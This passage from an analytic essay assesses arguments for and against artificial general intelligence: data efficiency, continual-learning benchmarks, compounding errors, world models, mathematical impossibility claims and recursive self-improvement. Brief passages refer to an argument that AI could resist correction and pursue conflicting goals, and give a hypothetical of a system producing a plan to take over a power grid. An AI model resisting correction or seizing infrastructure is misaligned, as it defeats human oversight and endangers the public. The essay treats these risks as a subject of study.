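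Learning within a prompt narrows the gap in a different way. A large model shown a single example of an unfamiliar notation will often use it correctly straight away, with no change to its weights. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, trained 530 people and some transformers (the type of network behind language models) on the same task. Varying the diversity and repetition of the examples changed whether learners worked out the rule or recalled past cases, and the effects were very similar in people and transformers. However, a model acquires this ability only after an enormous amount of training. Frank (2023) reports that models trained on human-sized amounts of text show no learning within a prompt.

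Size alone can't close the gap, though larger models need less data to reach the same loss and the brain has perhaps 100 trillion synapses, many more connections than the leading models are thought to have. When developers divide their computing budget well, the size and data terms of the Chinchilla formula are about equal. An infinitely large model would remove the size term, so the data term could double without raising the loss. With the data exponent β at 0.3, the data needed would fall by a factor of 2^(1/0.3), or about 10, which agrees with Patel's estimate.

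Better training recipes also reduce the data needed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reached the same loss with 5.17 times less data by repeating the data, enlarging the models and combining several of them. Even if the two savings multiplied fully, they would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 50, while the gap is a factor of over 100,000.

The most telling part of the data argument is how much teaching and practice a model needs for each additional skill. Patel says that developers hire at least hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, and that a model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each practice task. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn a new programming language. Evolution can't explain this difference, because the model has already completed its general training.

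The waste hardly matters where data are plentiful. Patel, who has since brought his forecasts forward, acknowledges that developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of conversations. The argument has more force for skills that leave few records. It would fail if a model learned a trade absent from its training data from the few hundred hours of practice that an apprentice gets. Models already do something similar in the small games of ARC-AGI-3, but a trade involves learning much more.

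### Learning on the job

Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience after training ends. Released models don't do this by updating their weights. When a chatbot seems to remember a user's birthday, it is reading the date from a separate store of notes. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares such a chatbot to the man in the film *Memento* who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for long-term memory storage because of this gap.

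Developers freeze the weights partly because the same weights hold everything a model has learned, so adjusting them for new material can damage what it learned before. Researchers described this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. According to *TFGN* (2026), a model that has just trained on Chinese may respond to an English prompt with Chinese characters, and one that has just trained on JavaScript may answer a mathematical question in code. Developers also freeze the weights so that test results still apply after release, since a model that kept changing would no longer be the one they had tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) raises this concern.

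One way around the problem is to give the model a long context, so that it rereads everything that has happened so far. *TFGN* puts the largest contexts in 2026 at 2 to 10 million tokens. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, an office worker takes in about 3.5 million words a year, or 4.6 million tokens, so a 10-million-token context would hold about two years of work. An agent that reads whole code libraries would fill it much sooner.

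Agents can also write notes for later use, which take less compute to reread but leave things out. Retraining does change the weights, but developers do it with large amounts of data at once. *TFGN* says these updates use about a trillion tokens, so the habits of one office would have very little effect.

Keeping a record of an experience doesn't guarantee learning from it. In *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to answer 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have obscure names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. An agent that works out the naming system early can answer later questions almost at once. Halfway through, the database's structure changes, making some of that knowledge false.

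To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues also ran each system with no memory of earlier questions. They then measured how much of the possible improvement its experience had brought:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has improved by 15 of a possible 60 points, a gain of 25 per cent. The best gain across six fields of work was 25.4 per cent, by Claude Sonnet 4.6 using only a long context. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2 per cent, and with ACE, a purpose-built memory system that cost more than any other in the test, it gained 8.6 per cent. The agents often kept early mistaken conclusions even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. New employees can be stubborn too, but most managers would worry about one who made only a quarter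 of the possible improvement.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) reports low scores even for stronger models. Its test has 120 professional tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and finished 23.3 per cent of the tasks. Letting agents revise failed work after feedback raised scores by a median of 5.3 percentage points across the systems.

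These figures are weaker evidence about learning than the benchmark's name implies. An agent that learned nothing but had a 75 per cent chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass about 46 per cent of all assignments and finish 24 per cent of the tasks, which is close to the actual result. Later assignments may be harder, so a steady pass rate could conceal some learning. Without a comparison like the one Asawa and colleagues made, we can't tell whether the agents learned.

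Research on updating the weights themselves has made some progress. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught Qwen3 models invented facts. A model that had seen only the bare statement of a fact could recite it but often couldn't use it. For example, it might repeat that a bridge opened in 1931 but be unable to say whether anyone could have crossed it in 1925. Training on varied restatements cut the gap between reciting and using facts from 27.4 percentage points to 5.4.

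*Are we in a continual learning overhang* argues that lasting updates to a model's weights may be closer than most people assume. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better notes and longer contexts will become quite useful in 2026 and 2027 even without such updates.

Frozen weights limit these systems, but freezing them is partly a choice, so it doesn't show that networks can't learn continually. Newer models have also overtaken the ones that both benchmarks tested. The decisive experiment would be to give an agent six months in one job, then compare it with a fresh copy on new tasks from that job. If the experienced agent outperformed the fresh copy by as much as an experienced employee outperforms a new one, without losing any other skills, the result would refute the argument that the gap is built in.

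### Small errors in long tasks

Yann LeCun's best-known argument against language models is that the chance of an error grows with the length of the output. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If every step has a chance *e* of going wrong, the chance that all *n* steps go right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. Goldfeder and colleagues cite a 2024 lecture in which LeCun presented this formula, and they conclude that the errors of such models "diverge exponentially with prediction length".

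With a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, the formula is devastating for long tasks. Repairs change the result a great deal:

| Steps | Success with no repairs | Success if 95% of errors are repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% |
| 500 | under 1% | 78% |
| 5,000 | practically 0% | 8% |

Both columns use the same formula. If an agent makes errors at 1 per cent of steps but catches and repairs 95 per cent of them, lasting damage occurs at 0.05 per cent of steps. Its chance of completing 500 steps without lasting damage is then 0.9995^500, or about 0.78.

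LeCun's formula wrongly assumes that every error is final. An agent that mistypes a command sees an error message and types it again, as a programmer would. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude found in November 2026 runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and independent checking programs accepted every step. If one line in a million contained a mistake that nobody could fix, the chance of a correct proof would be about 1 in 24 million. Alpöge and Claude could produce a correct proof because Lean rejects bad steps, which they could then replace.

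The arithmetic still applies to the errors that remain, so success depends heavily on how many errors an agent catches. If it caught half of them, it would complete 8 per cent of 500-step tasks. Agents may well catch few of their errors in open-ended work. GPT-6 Astra mistook its own faulty settings for a discovery, and Fable 5.2 didn't detect that its literature course was dull. The formula also wrongly assumes that steps are independent. The agents that Asawa and colleagues tested could carry one wrong conclusion through many later answers.

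An earlier dispute, over the June 2025 paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, also concerned errors over long sequences. Apple researchers gave puzzles of increasing size to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time. Accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size, and many sceptics concluded that the models weren't really reasoning.

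Critics replied that the models had to write out every move. A tower of *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 discs. A model that made an average of one error in 10,000 moves would complete that tower without a mistake in only about 4 per cent of attempts. Models could write a program to generate the moves when critics asked for one. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study also had no solution. These objections don't explain why the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the point of collapse, although they had room for more. The study tested models from early 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest.

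To refute LeCun's argument, researchers would need to give agents open-ended tasks of increasing length, with no outside checker, and measure how often they succeed. If the agents' success rate fell no faster than skilled people's as tasks got longer, compounding errors would not be a special weakness of language models.

### Does predicting text produce a model of the world?

A world model is an internal representation of how things work, which a system can use to predict the results of an action. Someone carrying a sofa towards a doorway uses one to see that the sofa will have to go through on its end. In 2022 LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would "never approximate human intelligence". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, took the opposite view a year later, arguing that a network has to learn about people and the world to predict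 what people write. Melanie Mitchell, who quotes both in The Yale Review, leans towards LeCun. Unlike people, a language model in training doesn't seek out information, act on the world or care about what happens.

LeCun instead proposes a system that predicts a compact description of a situation rather than every word or pixel. A person can foresee that a falling glass will break without predicting where each splinter will land. Such a system could try out actions in its internal model before taking them, which Goldfeder and colleagues expect would let it adapt quickly to new tasks.

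Dreamer 4, built by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap in 2025, is among the best demonstrations so far. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, it learned a simulator of the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, then practised only in that simulator. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds, which takes a long series of steps, without practising in the game itself. It could learn most of the effects of actions even when only 100 of those hours included a record of the keys and mouse movements. This is some evidence against Bouchard's claim that AI can't learn from video in anything like the way language models learn from text, although one game is far simpler than a kitchen.

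According to the NYU Center for Data Science's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026), LeCun has also worked with Ying Wang and others on a world model that adjusts while it plans, for instance when an object turns out to be lighter than expected. If this approach works widely, it would also address frozen learning.

Interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a network, can help answer whether language models already contain world models. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could still read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to match. Learning to predict sequences can therefore produce an internal model that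 the network uses.

Such a model may also be badly wrong even when its predictions look good. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes through Manhattan. It gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by its answers included impossible streets, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers forced it to take detours.

Tests of whether learning transfers from one field to another have had similarly mixed results. In an experiment that *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* also describes, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on abstract patterns that spread across a grid according to hidden rules. The network then learned ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as an untrained one. Training first on the patterns even helped more than training first on ten times as much web text. The patterns contain no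 words or facts, so the network must have learned something more general, probably a tendency to infer rules from context.

On the other side, Mitchell cites a study in which Apple researchers added an irrelevant remark to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, a boy picks some kiwis, five of which are a bit smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse on such problems, although anyone who can picture a small kiwi knows it still counts.

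The claim that text prediction yields no world model is therefore false, at least for small worlds like a board game. A weaker claim, that these world models are patchy and unlike ours, fits the evidence much better. LeCun and Browning's sentence also applies to fewer and fewer systems, since developers now train many on images and video as well as text. An agent could refute the weaker claim by accurately predicting the effects of its actions in an unfamiliar workshop or office, even after somebody rearranged the place. GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games were an early success of this sort, in worlds with very few parts.

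### What practice on checkable tasks changed

Scaling laws describe how well a model imitates text, but much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program marks each one, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more probable. Nobody needs to have written down the solution, but the model needs some chance of success to begin with. If one attempt in a thousand works, a thousand attempts will include at least one success 63 per cent of the time. If only one in a million works, that falls to 0.1 per cent, and the model usually has nothing to learn from. Experts' worked examples matter because they raise the initial chance of success.

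Bouchard wrote in November 2025 that language models had not produced a single correct and novel idea in any academic field, and doubted that a million times more data and computing power would change this. Within about a year, models had found the main arguments behind the new results on 3SUM and the invariant subspace problem. Bouchard also relied on the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up reinforcement learning by the same factor again would take five times the world's present electricity. The calculation assumes developers keep using the same training method, and models have improved greatly since then without that expansion.

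Reinforcement learning reaches open-ended work less directly, because a program has to be able to mark the results. Developers pay experts to list what a good legal brief or market report should contain, and another model checks each item. *Continual Learning Exam* has 16,125 such criteria and suggests that developers also use its tasks for training. A graphic can satisfy a long list of criteria and still obscure its main point, as Fable 5.1's did at Epoch. Fable 5.2's large gain on freelance projects shows that open-ended performance can rise, but it is unclear whether the cause was practice on checkable tasks, expert marking schemes or something else. Researchers could test the effect of practice on checkable tasks by giving a model extra training in only mathematics and code, then comparing its performance on private open-ended tasks before and after.

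*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests that where marking real attempts is slow or expensive, models could practise inside a learned simulator of the world, as Dreamer 4 does. Nobody has yet built a simulator general enough for office work. If such a simulator is what's missing, sceptics like Newport are right that more of the same won't be enough, but the wait need not be long. One commenter on the post points out that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became central to every leading model's training during 2025, and that developers could scale up the next idea just as fast once somebody has it.

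## Is general intelligence in a machine impossible in principle?

If today's systems lack an idea needed for general intelligence, somebody may have it next year. An argument that machines will never have general intelligence must therefore identify an obstacle that no new idea could remove. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think they have found one in mathematics. They describe it in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), and a reviewer, Simon (2023), calls the book's main argument original. They defended it again in October 2026.

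### Systems without a model

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish complex systems from "logic systems", such as a pendulum clock, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. The weather, an economy and a living body are complex because their parts affect one another, energy flows in and out, and their behaviour depends on context and can take new forms. Scientists can model parts of a complex system for limited purposes, but never the whole, according to Landgrebe and Smith. They conclude that no computer, however fast, could reproduce the intelligence of a living person, because it would have no adequate model to run.

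Conversation is one of their main examples. Each remark changes the context and may change what the speakers want from each other, so two people can soon be discussing something no earlier conversation covered.

The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Rolling one die 6,000 times gives an average of about 3.5, and so does rolling 6,000 dice once. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages differ or the long-run average doesn't exist, so what happens in one case depends on how it started and what has happened since.

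Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum. That is a multiplier of √0.9, or about 0.949, for each round, a loss of about 5 per cent. For players who start with $100, the two figures soon move far apart:

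| Rounds | Average wealth | Wealth after equal wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110 | $90 |
| 10 | $163 | $59 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | $0.52 |

After 100 rounds, only about 14 per cent of players have more than they started with, and about 1 per cent have reached the average. A few lucky players hold nearly all the money. Someone who knew only the average would recommend the gamble to everybody, and most who took the advice would be ruined.

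Machine learning also relies on averages. Developers measure a model's average error on a sample of cases and expect a similar error in use. This is reasonable if the new cases come from the same source as the sample, but if the source has changed, a low error on the sample does not guarantee a low error in use. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are always changing in this way, and that no sample of them can therefore be adequate.

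Landgrebe and Smith are right that the guarantee of success disappears, but a machine may still succeed without one. Their example also shows that a process can be non-ergodic yet easy to model. A single line describes the gamble, and we have just used it to work out what share of players will be ahead after 100 rounds. They anticipate this and reply that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack the recurrent patterns that a model needs. Their argument therefore depends on that claim, which is hard to accept for human behaviour as a whole. People greet one another, queue, haggle and apologise in ways that are familiar enough for strangers to cope. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that language models capture mostly correct syntax.

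### Neural networks and physics

Defenders of AGI sometimes cite the universal approximation theorem. Under this theorem, a neural network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired over a bounded range of inputs, provided the layer is large enough. A continuous function is a rule that turns inputs into outputs without sudden jumps. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can approximate it.

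Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. They add that the theorem covers a fixed function over a bounded range, while the situations people face are open-ended and keep changing. It also assumes that there is a stable rule to approximate, which they deny. The first two points are correct, and they make the theorem a poor argument that AGI will arrive. The third is weaker, because a response that seems to follow no stable rule may follow a rule that depends on what came before. For example, "fine" means something different after a quarrel, and a language model receives the quarrel as part of its input.

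A deeper objection comes from physics. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which an ordinary computer can't do for quantum systems. The brain is a finite physical system, so by this principle such a computer could simulate it and do whatever it does.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that nobody has proved Deutsch's principle. Even if it is true, they argue, simulating a brain would require measuring the exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and everything around the brain that affects it, which nobody could do. They add that a perfect simulation would follow only one possible course of events and would not predict an open environment.

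The measurement problem is a good reason not to expect an atom-by-atom copy of anyone's brain. But the last reply is too large a concession. A simulated person who followed one possible course of events could still learn a trade and hold a conversation, and we call people intelligent without requiring them to predict the future.

Landgrebe and Smith also write that simulation could be possible in principle even if the necessary models cannot be obtained in practice. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), their book made the stronger claim that a solution cannot be found "for a priori reasons of mathematics", regardless of the data, hardware or people involved.

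### Copying a brain and matching it

In the main published criticism of the book, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, William Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at Smith's university, distinguishes between having no known method for modelling complex systems and there being no possible method. He compares the book's argument with a real proof of impossibility, Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing showed that such a program would lead to a contradiction, which rules out every method, including those nobody has invented. Landgrebe and Smith derive no contradiction from AGI. They say that it would take a mathematical advance greater than the invention of calculus, and cite physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that no such advance will come. Rapaport answers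 that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

He also denies that AGI requires a copy of the brain. A machine may produce the same results as a person by a different process, as a pocket calculator does. Copying a brain is hard. Biologists have mapped all the connections between the roundworm *C. elegans*'s 302 neurons, yet, as Astral Codex Ten pointed out in 2023, nobody could model its behaviour. But Deep Blue's engineers built a machine that beat Kasparov at chess without modelling his brain. Rapaport compares the book's argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

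Landgrebe and Smith could reply that human behaviour is complex too, so a machine that only matched the behaviour would still need a model of it. But people don't have a complete model of it either. Rapaport argues that every useful model leaves things out, and that a mind that tried to consider everything would be too overwhelmed to act. Landgrebe and Smith also require self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Rapaport similarly argues that human drivers come nowhere near that standard, and that a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be good enough.

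People also face a changing world with limited past data. Someone who moves abroad for a new job has only their earlier life to learn from, and usually manages. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain can respond well to non-ergodic processes without preparation, which is what they mean by intelligence. As strict materialists, they must accept that a physical system can do this. A changing world and limited past data therefore can't be enough to make intelligence impossible. Landgrebe and Smith need a further reason why a computer could never do the same. They argue that we can't build the model, but evolution built brains without any mathematical model.

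Some of their predictions can be checked. They wrote that it was "impossible to even begin to collect" the data needed to train a neural network that could respond appropriately to any conversation as a whole. By July 2023, Rapaport thought ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, though he denied that it understood what it was saying. This matters because the book treats mastery of language as sufficient for AGI.

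In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material". As stated, this is false. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not in any model's training data, and neither were the private games in which Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did well. Landgrebe and Smith could narrow the prediction to exclude mathematics and games, which are logic systems because they have fixed rules. That distinction is fair, and it fits the models' failures at open-ended work. However, the models now do part of that work acceptably, so Landgrebe and Smith would have to say where progress will stop and why.

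Landgrebe and Smith might say that it will stop at practical skill, which the book's second edition discusses. People do much of what they can do unconsciously, such as catching a slipping plate, and Landgrebe and Smith believe that nobody could ever supply training data for it. Although nobody has written down how to catch a plate, a robot with cameras and force sensors can record its own attempts and learn from the results, including many failures.

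Astral Codex Ten suggests that the book's argument may be a stronger case against safe AI than against AI itself. People often build things they don't fully understand, and nobody designed the individual weights of a language model. If mathematics cannot predict how a complex system will behave, nobody can formally guarantee that a very capable machine will stay safe. On this reading, Landgrebe and Smith's argument makes premise 4 of the warning argument, about conflicting goals and resistance to correction, more worrying without refuting premise 1.

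### A proof that learning would take too long

One can also accept that a suitable program exists but deny that anyone could find it. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) separates arguments that something is uncomputable (no program could do it) from arguments that it is intractable (the computation would take far too long). For example, a search that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about a thousand steps when n is 10. When n is 100, it would take about 40,000 years on a machine that performed a billion billion steps a second.

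Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present a proof of intractability in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They assume that human thought is a form of computation, so a program for it exists. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to find such a program by learning from examples. She can draw as many accurate, unbiased examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them, and can use any learning method, including those not yet invented.

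She also has to meet only a very low standard. Her program A must satisfy:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation, drawn at random, and n is the length of its description in bits.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a person might show in situation s.
- |B_s|/|B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random.
- ε(n) is a small margin above chance, which may shrink as situations get longer, but not too quickly.

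Suppose there are 100 possible behaviours and people might show any of five in a given situation. Guessing at random succeeds 5 per cent of the time, so a program that succeeded 5.1 per cent of the time could be good enough. Dr. Ingenia's method needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program, so it can sometimes fail.

The proof works by contradiction, using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The task is to determine, from example questions with yes-or-no answers, which of two cases holds: either a short, fast program predicts every answer, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists believe it has no fast general solution.

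Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect predictor must exist, and if repeated attempts failed to beat chance, a perfect predictor almost certainly doesn't exist. She would have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so her fast method can't exist.

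From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human in casual use but behaves very differently under rigorous testing. They add that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because any fast way to make and join the pieces would also be a fast way to make the whole mind.

In his reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) finds a gap between the proof and the conclusion drawn from it. He points out that the examples start out as human behaviour, but in the proof they can come from any source that a fast program can sample. The method therefore has to work on Perfect-vs-Chance examples, which have no special connection with people. Human behaviour is highly structured. A person's chess moves, for instance, nearly always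 follow the rules. A method could learn from data like these and still fail on data scrambled with a secret code.

Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would rule out things that computers already do. The mathematics doesn't change if we replace "human-like behaviour" with "correct labels for photographs", yet neural networks have learned to label the photographs in the well-known ImageNet collection. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Van Rooij and colleagues have established that no fast method learns every possible pattern, which computer scientists already knew. Their ideal conditions make Dr. Ingenia's task easier in some ways, but requiring her method to work for any source of data makes it much harder.

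Language models also provide evidence against the claim by van Rooij's group that real systems fail to meet even the low standard in the theorem. Predicting the next word that a person wrote is a small piece of human behaviour, and even Pythia-160M, a tiny model, did it far better than chance.

A defender could try to repair the proof by noting that people can carry out complicated procedures, such as encrypting a message by hand, some of which nobody could learn from the results alone. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for such work, and that including the written steps in the data may make learning easier. The procedures may also already exist as computer code that a model could learn from. To fix the proof, somebody would need to define human-like behaviour precisely and then show that this behaviour, with all its structure, is too hard to learn. Guerzhoy doesn't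 claim to have shown that it is learnable. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable, and the claim that it is inevitable was one of their main targets.

### No free lunch

The No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, seems to rule out general intelligence more directly. Roughly, it states that all learning methods do equally well on average over all possible problems, so a method that does better than its rivals on some problems must do worse on others.

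Suppose two forecasters see whether it rained on each of three days and have to predict the fourth. One always predicts the same weather as the day before, and the other always predicts the opposite. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible sequences of wet and dry days. Each forecaster is right in exactly eight of them, as is anyone using any other rule, because every three-day record can be followed by either a wet day or a dry one.

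However, the 16 sequences are equally common only if the weather has no pattern. In most places wet days tend to follow wet days, so the first forecaster will do better. The theorem counts every conceivable world equally, and in nearly all of those worlds the past is no guide to the future, but in ours it often is. A learning method can use this through its inductive bias, the assumptions that lead it to prefer some patterns to others. Networks for recognising images, for example, have a design that suits the structure of natural pictures.

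Goldfeder and colleagues rely on this theorem when they call universal intelligence unachievable. They add that a system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have practically none for each. This is a sound objection to a machine meant to be the best at every conceivable problem, but not to AGI as most people define it, which only has to cover what people can do. The human brain covers that range even though it is subject to the same theorem. Even Legg and Hutter's very broad measure partly avoids the problem, because its weights favour simple environments.

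### Gödel, know-how and the Chinese Room

J. R. Lucas in 1961, and Roger Penrose in 1989 and 1994, based their case on a theorem by Kurt Gödel. Gödel showed that if a computer could follow a set of rules for proving statements about whole numbers, and those rules are rich enough and never lead to a contradiction, there is a true statement that they can't prove. According to Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025), Lucas and Penrose argued that a mathematician can see that this statement is true, so human insight goes beyond any program. The standard reply is that the mathematician knows the statement is true only if the rules are free of contradiction, and nobody could be sure of that for rules complicated enough to describe a human mind. The argument also assumes that human reasoning is infallible, and *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to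 Actual Cognition* (2019) notes that this assumption concerned both Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman. People make mistakes, and Gödel's theorem sets no such limit on a program that is allowed to make them too.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from 1972 that everyday competence is mostly know-how, which people gain by living in the world with a body and can't write down as rules. A related difficulty, the frame problem, is that a program needs a way to work out what an action leaves unchanged. If a robot moves a cup, its programmer may have to tell it that the cup keeps its colour and the wall stays up. The usual reply is that Dreyfus was right about the AI of his time, whose programmers wrote the rules by hand, but neural networks learn from examples without anyone stating the rules. His emphasis on the body still has some force, because robots lag so far behind chatbots. But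 that lag is better evidence that physical skills will take longest than that general intelligence in a machine is impossible.

In 1980, John Searle used his Chinese Room thought experiment to argue that running a program isn't enough for understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for matching symbols. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, but he understands none of it. The most common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still understand no Chinese. Rapaport argues that an imitation of thinking can sometimes be real thinking, just as a simulated addition gives a real sum even though a simulated storm gets no one wet. Philosophers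 still disagree about whether simulated understanding would be real understanding.

### Behaviour and understanding

Searle's argument differs from the others because his room answers every question perfectly. He didn't argue that a machine must fail at some task, and he even called our bodies, with their brains, machines. Landgrebe and Smith, van Rooij and colleagues, Lucas and Penrose all claim there is something a computer can't do, or that nobody could train it to do. If any of them were right, the limit should eventually show up in what machines do. No performance test could show whether Searle was right. Goldfeder and colleagues leave subjective experience out of their definitions of intelligence for a similar reason, since engineers would have nothing to measure.

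The warning argument depends only on claims about behaviour. Even the "goals" in premise 4 need not involve inner experience. A chess program has a goal in this sense if it keeps choosing moves that lead towards checkmate and finds another way when its opponent blocks the first. Consciousness matters for whether a machine can suffer, or whether switching it off would wrong it. But if the Chinese Room could produce a workable plan for taking over a power grid, the danger to the grid would be the same whether or not anything in the room understood the plan.

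## Would AI that improves itself run away to superintelligence?

A machine that could do everything people do could also do AI research, whether or not it understood the work. Premise 3 of the warning argument depends on the loop Good described, which researchers now call recursive self-improvement.

A machine can go on improving itself forever without getting very far. If the first redesign adds 10 points of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20 points. Self-improvement therefore need not lead to an intelligence explosion, although I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, that no explosion need follow if ideas become harder to find or if the research has to wait for something that intelligence can't supply.

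The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) stated the argument more carefully in *The Singularity*. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as people, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that, unless something prevents one of these steps, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

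The last step relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine builds a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the newest machine after 50 generations is about 117 times (1.1⁵⁰) as intelligent as the first, assuming intelligence can be measured this way. In the example where the gains keep halving, the thesis is false and the improvement levels off. Chalmers therefore replaced Good's certainty with a claim that might be testable.

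### Harder ideas and a limited world

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, attacked the argument in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and most of what people can do comes from the tools, books and institutions that earlier generations left them. Improving the brain alone would therefore achieve little. Chollet also pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and computers for making more discoveries. Yet in his view science advances at a roughly steady pace, despite exponential growth in the effort that goes into it.

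The first objection is weaker against AI that does AI research, because the surroundings it needs are mostly computers, which companies have already built. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August 2026, according to *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026). The second objection depends on how one measures progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's text prediction by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. That progress is exponential rather than linear, though the number of researchers was also growing fast.

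David Thorstad, another philosopher, develops the point about effort in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance, for example in chess. He concludes that a long period of accelerating growth would be extraordinary, and that defenders of the singularity hypothesis have not given strong enough evidence to expect one.

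The history of chips is a good reason to doubt Good's claim that self-improving machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. However, chip density did keep doubling for decades, because companies kept hiring more researchers. If the researchers are software, which chips never were, better software increases research effort, and the outcome depends on whether that effort grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

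### A race between effort and difficulty

Economists have a standard model of this race, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. A simple version is:

growth rate of S = k × R^a / S^b

- S is the level of AI software, meaning how much ability developers get from a given amount of computing power.
- R is research effort.
- a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If a is 0.5, it raises the growth rate by only 41 per cent.
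- b measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software improves.
- k is a constant that sets the starting speed.

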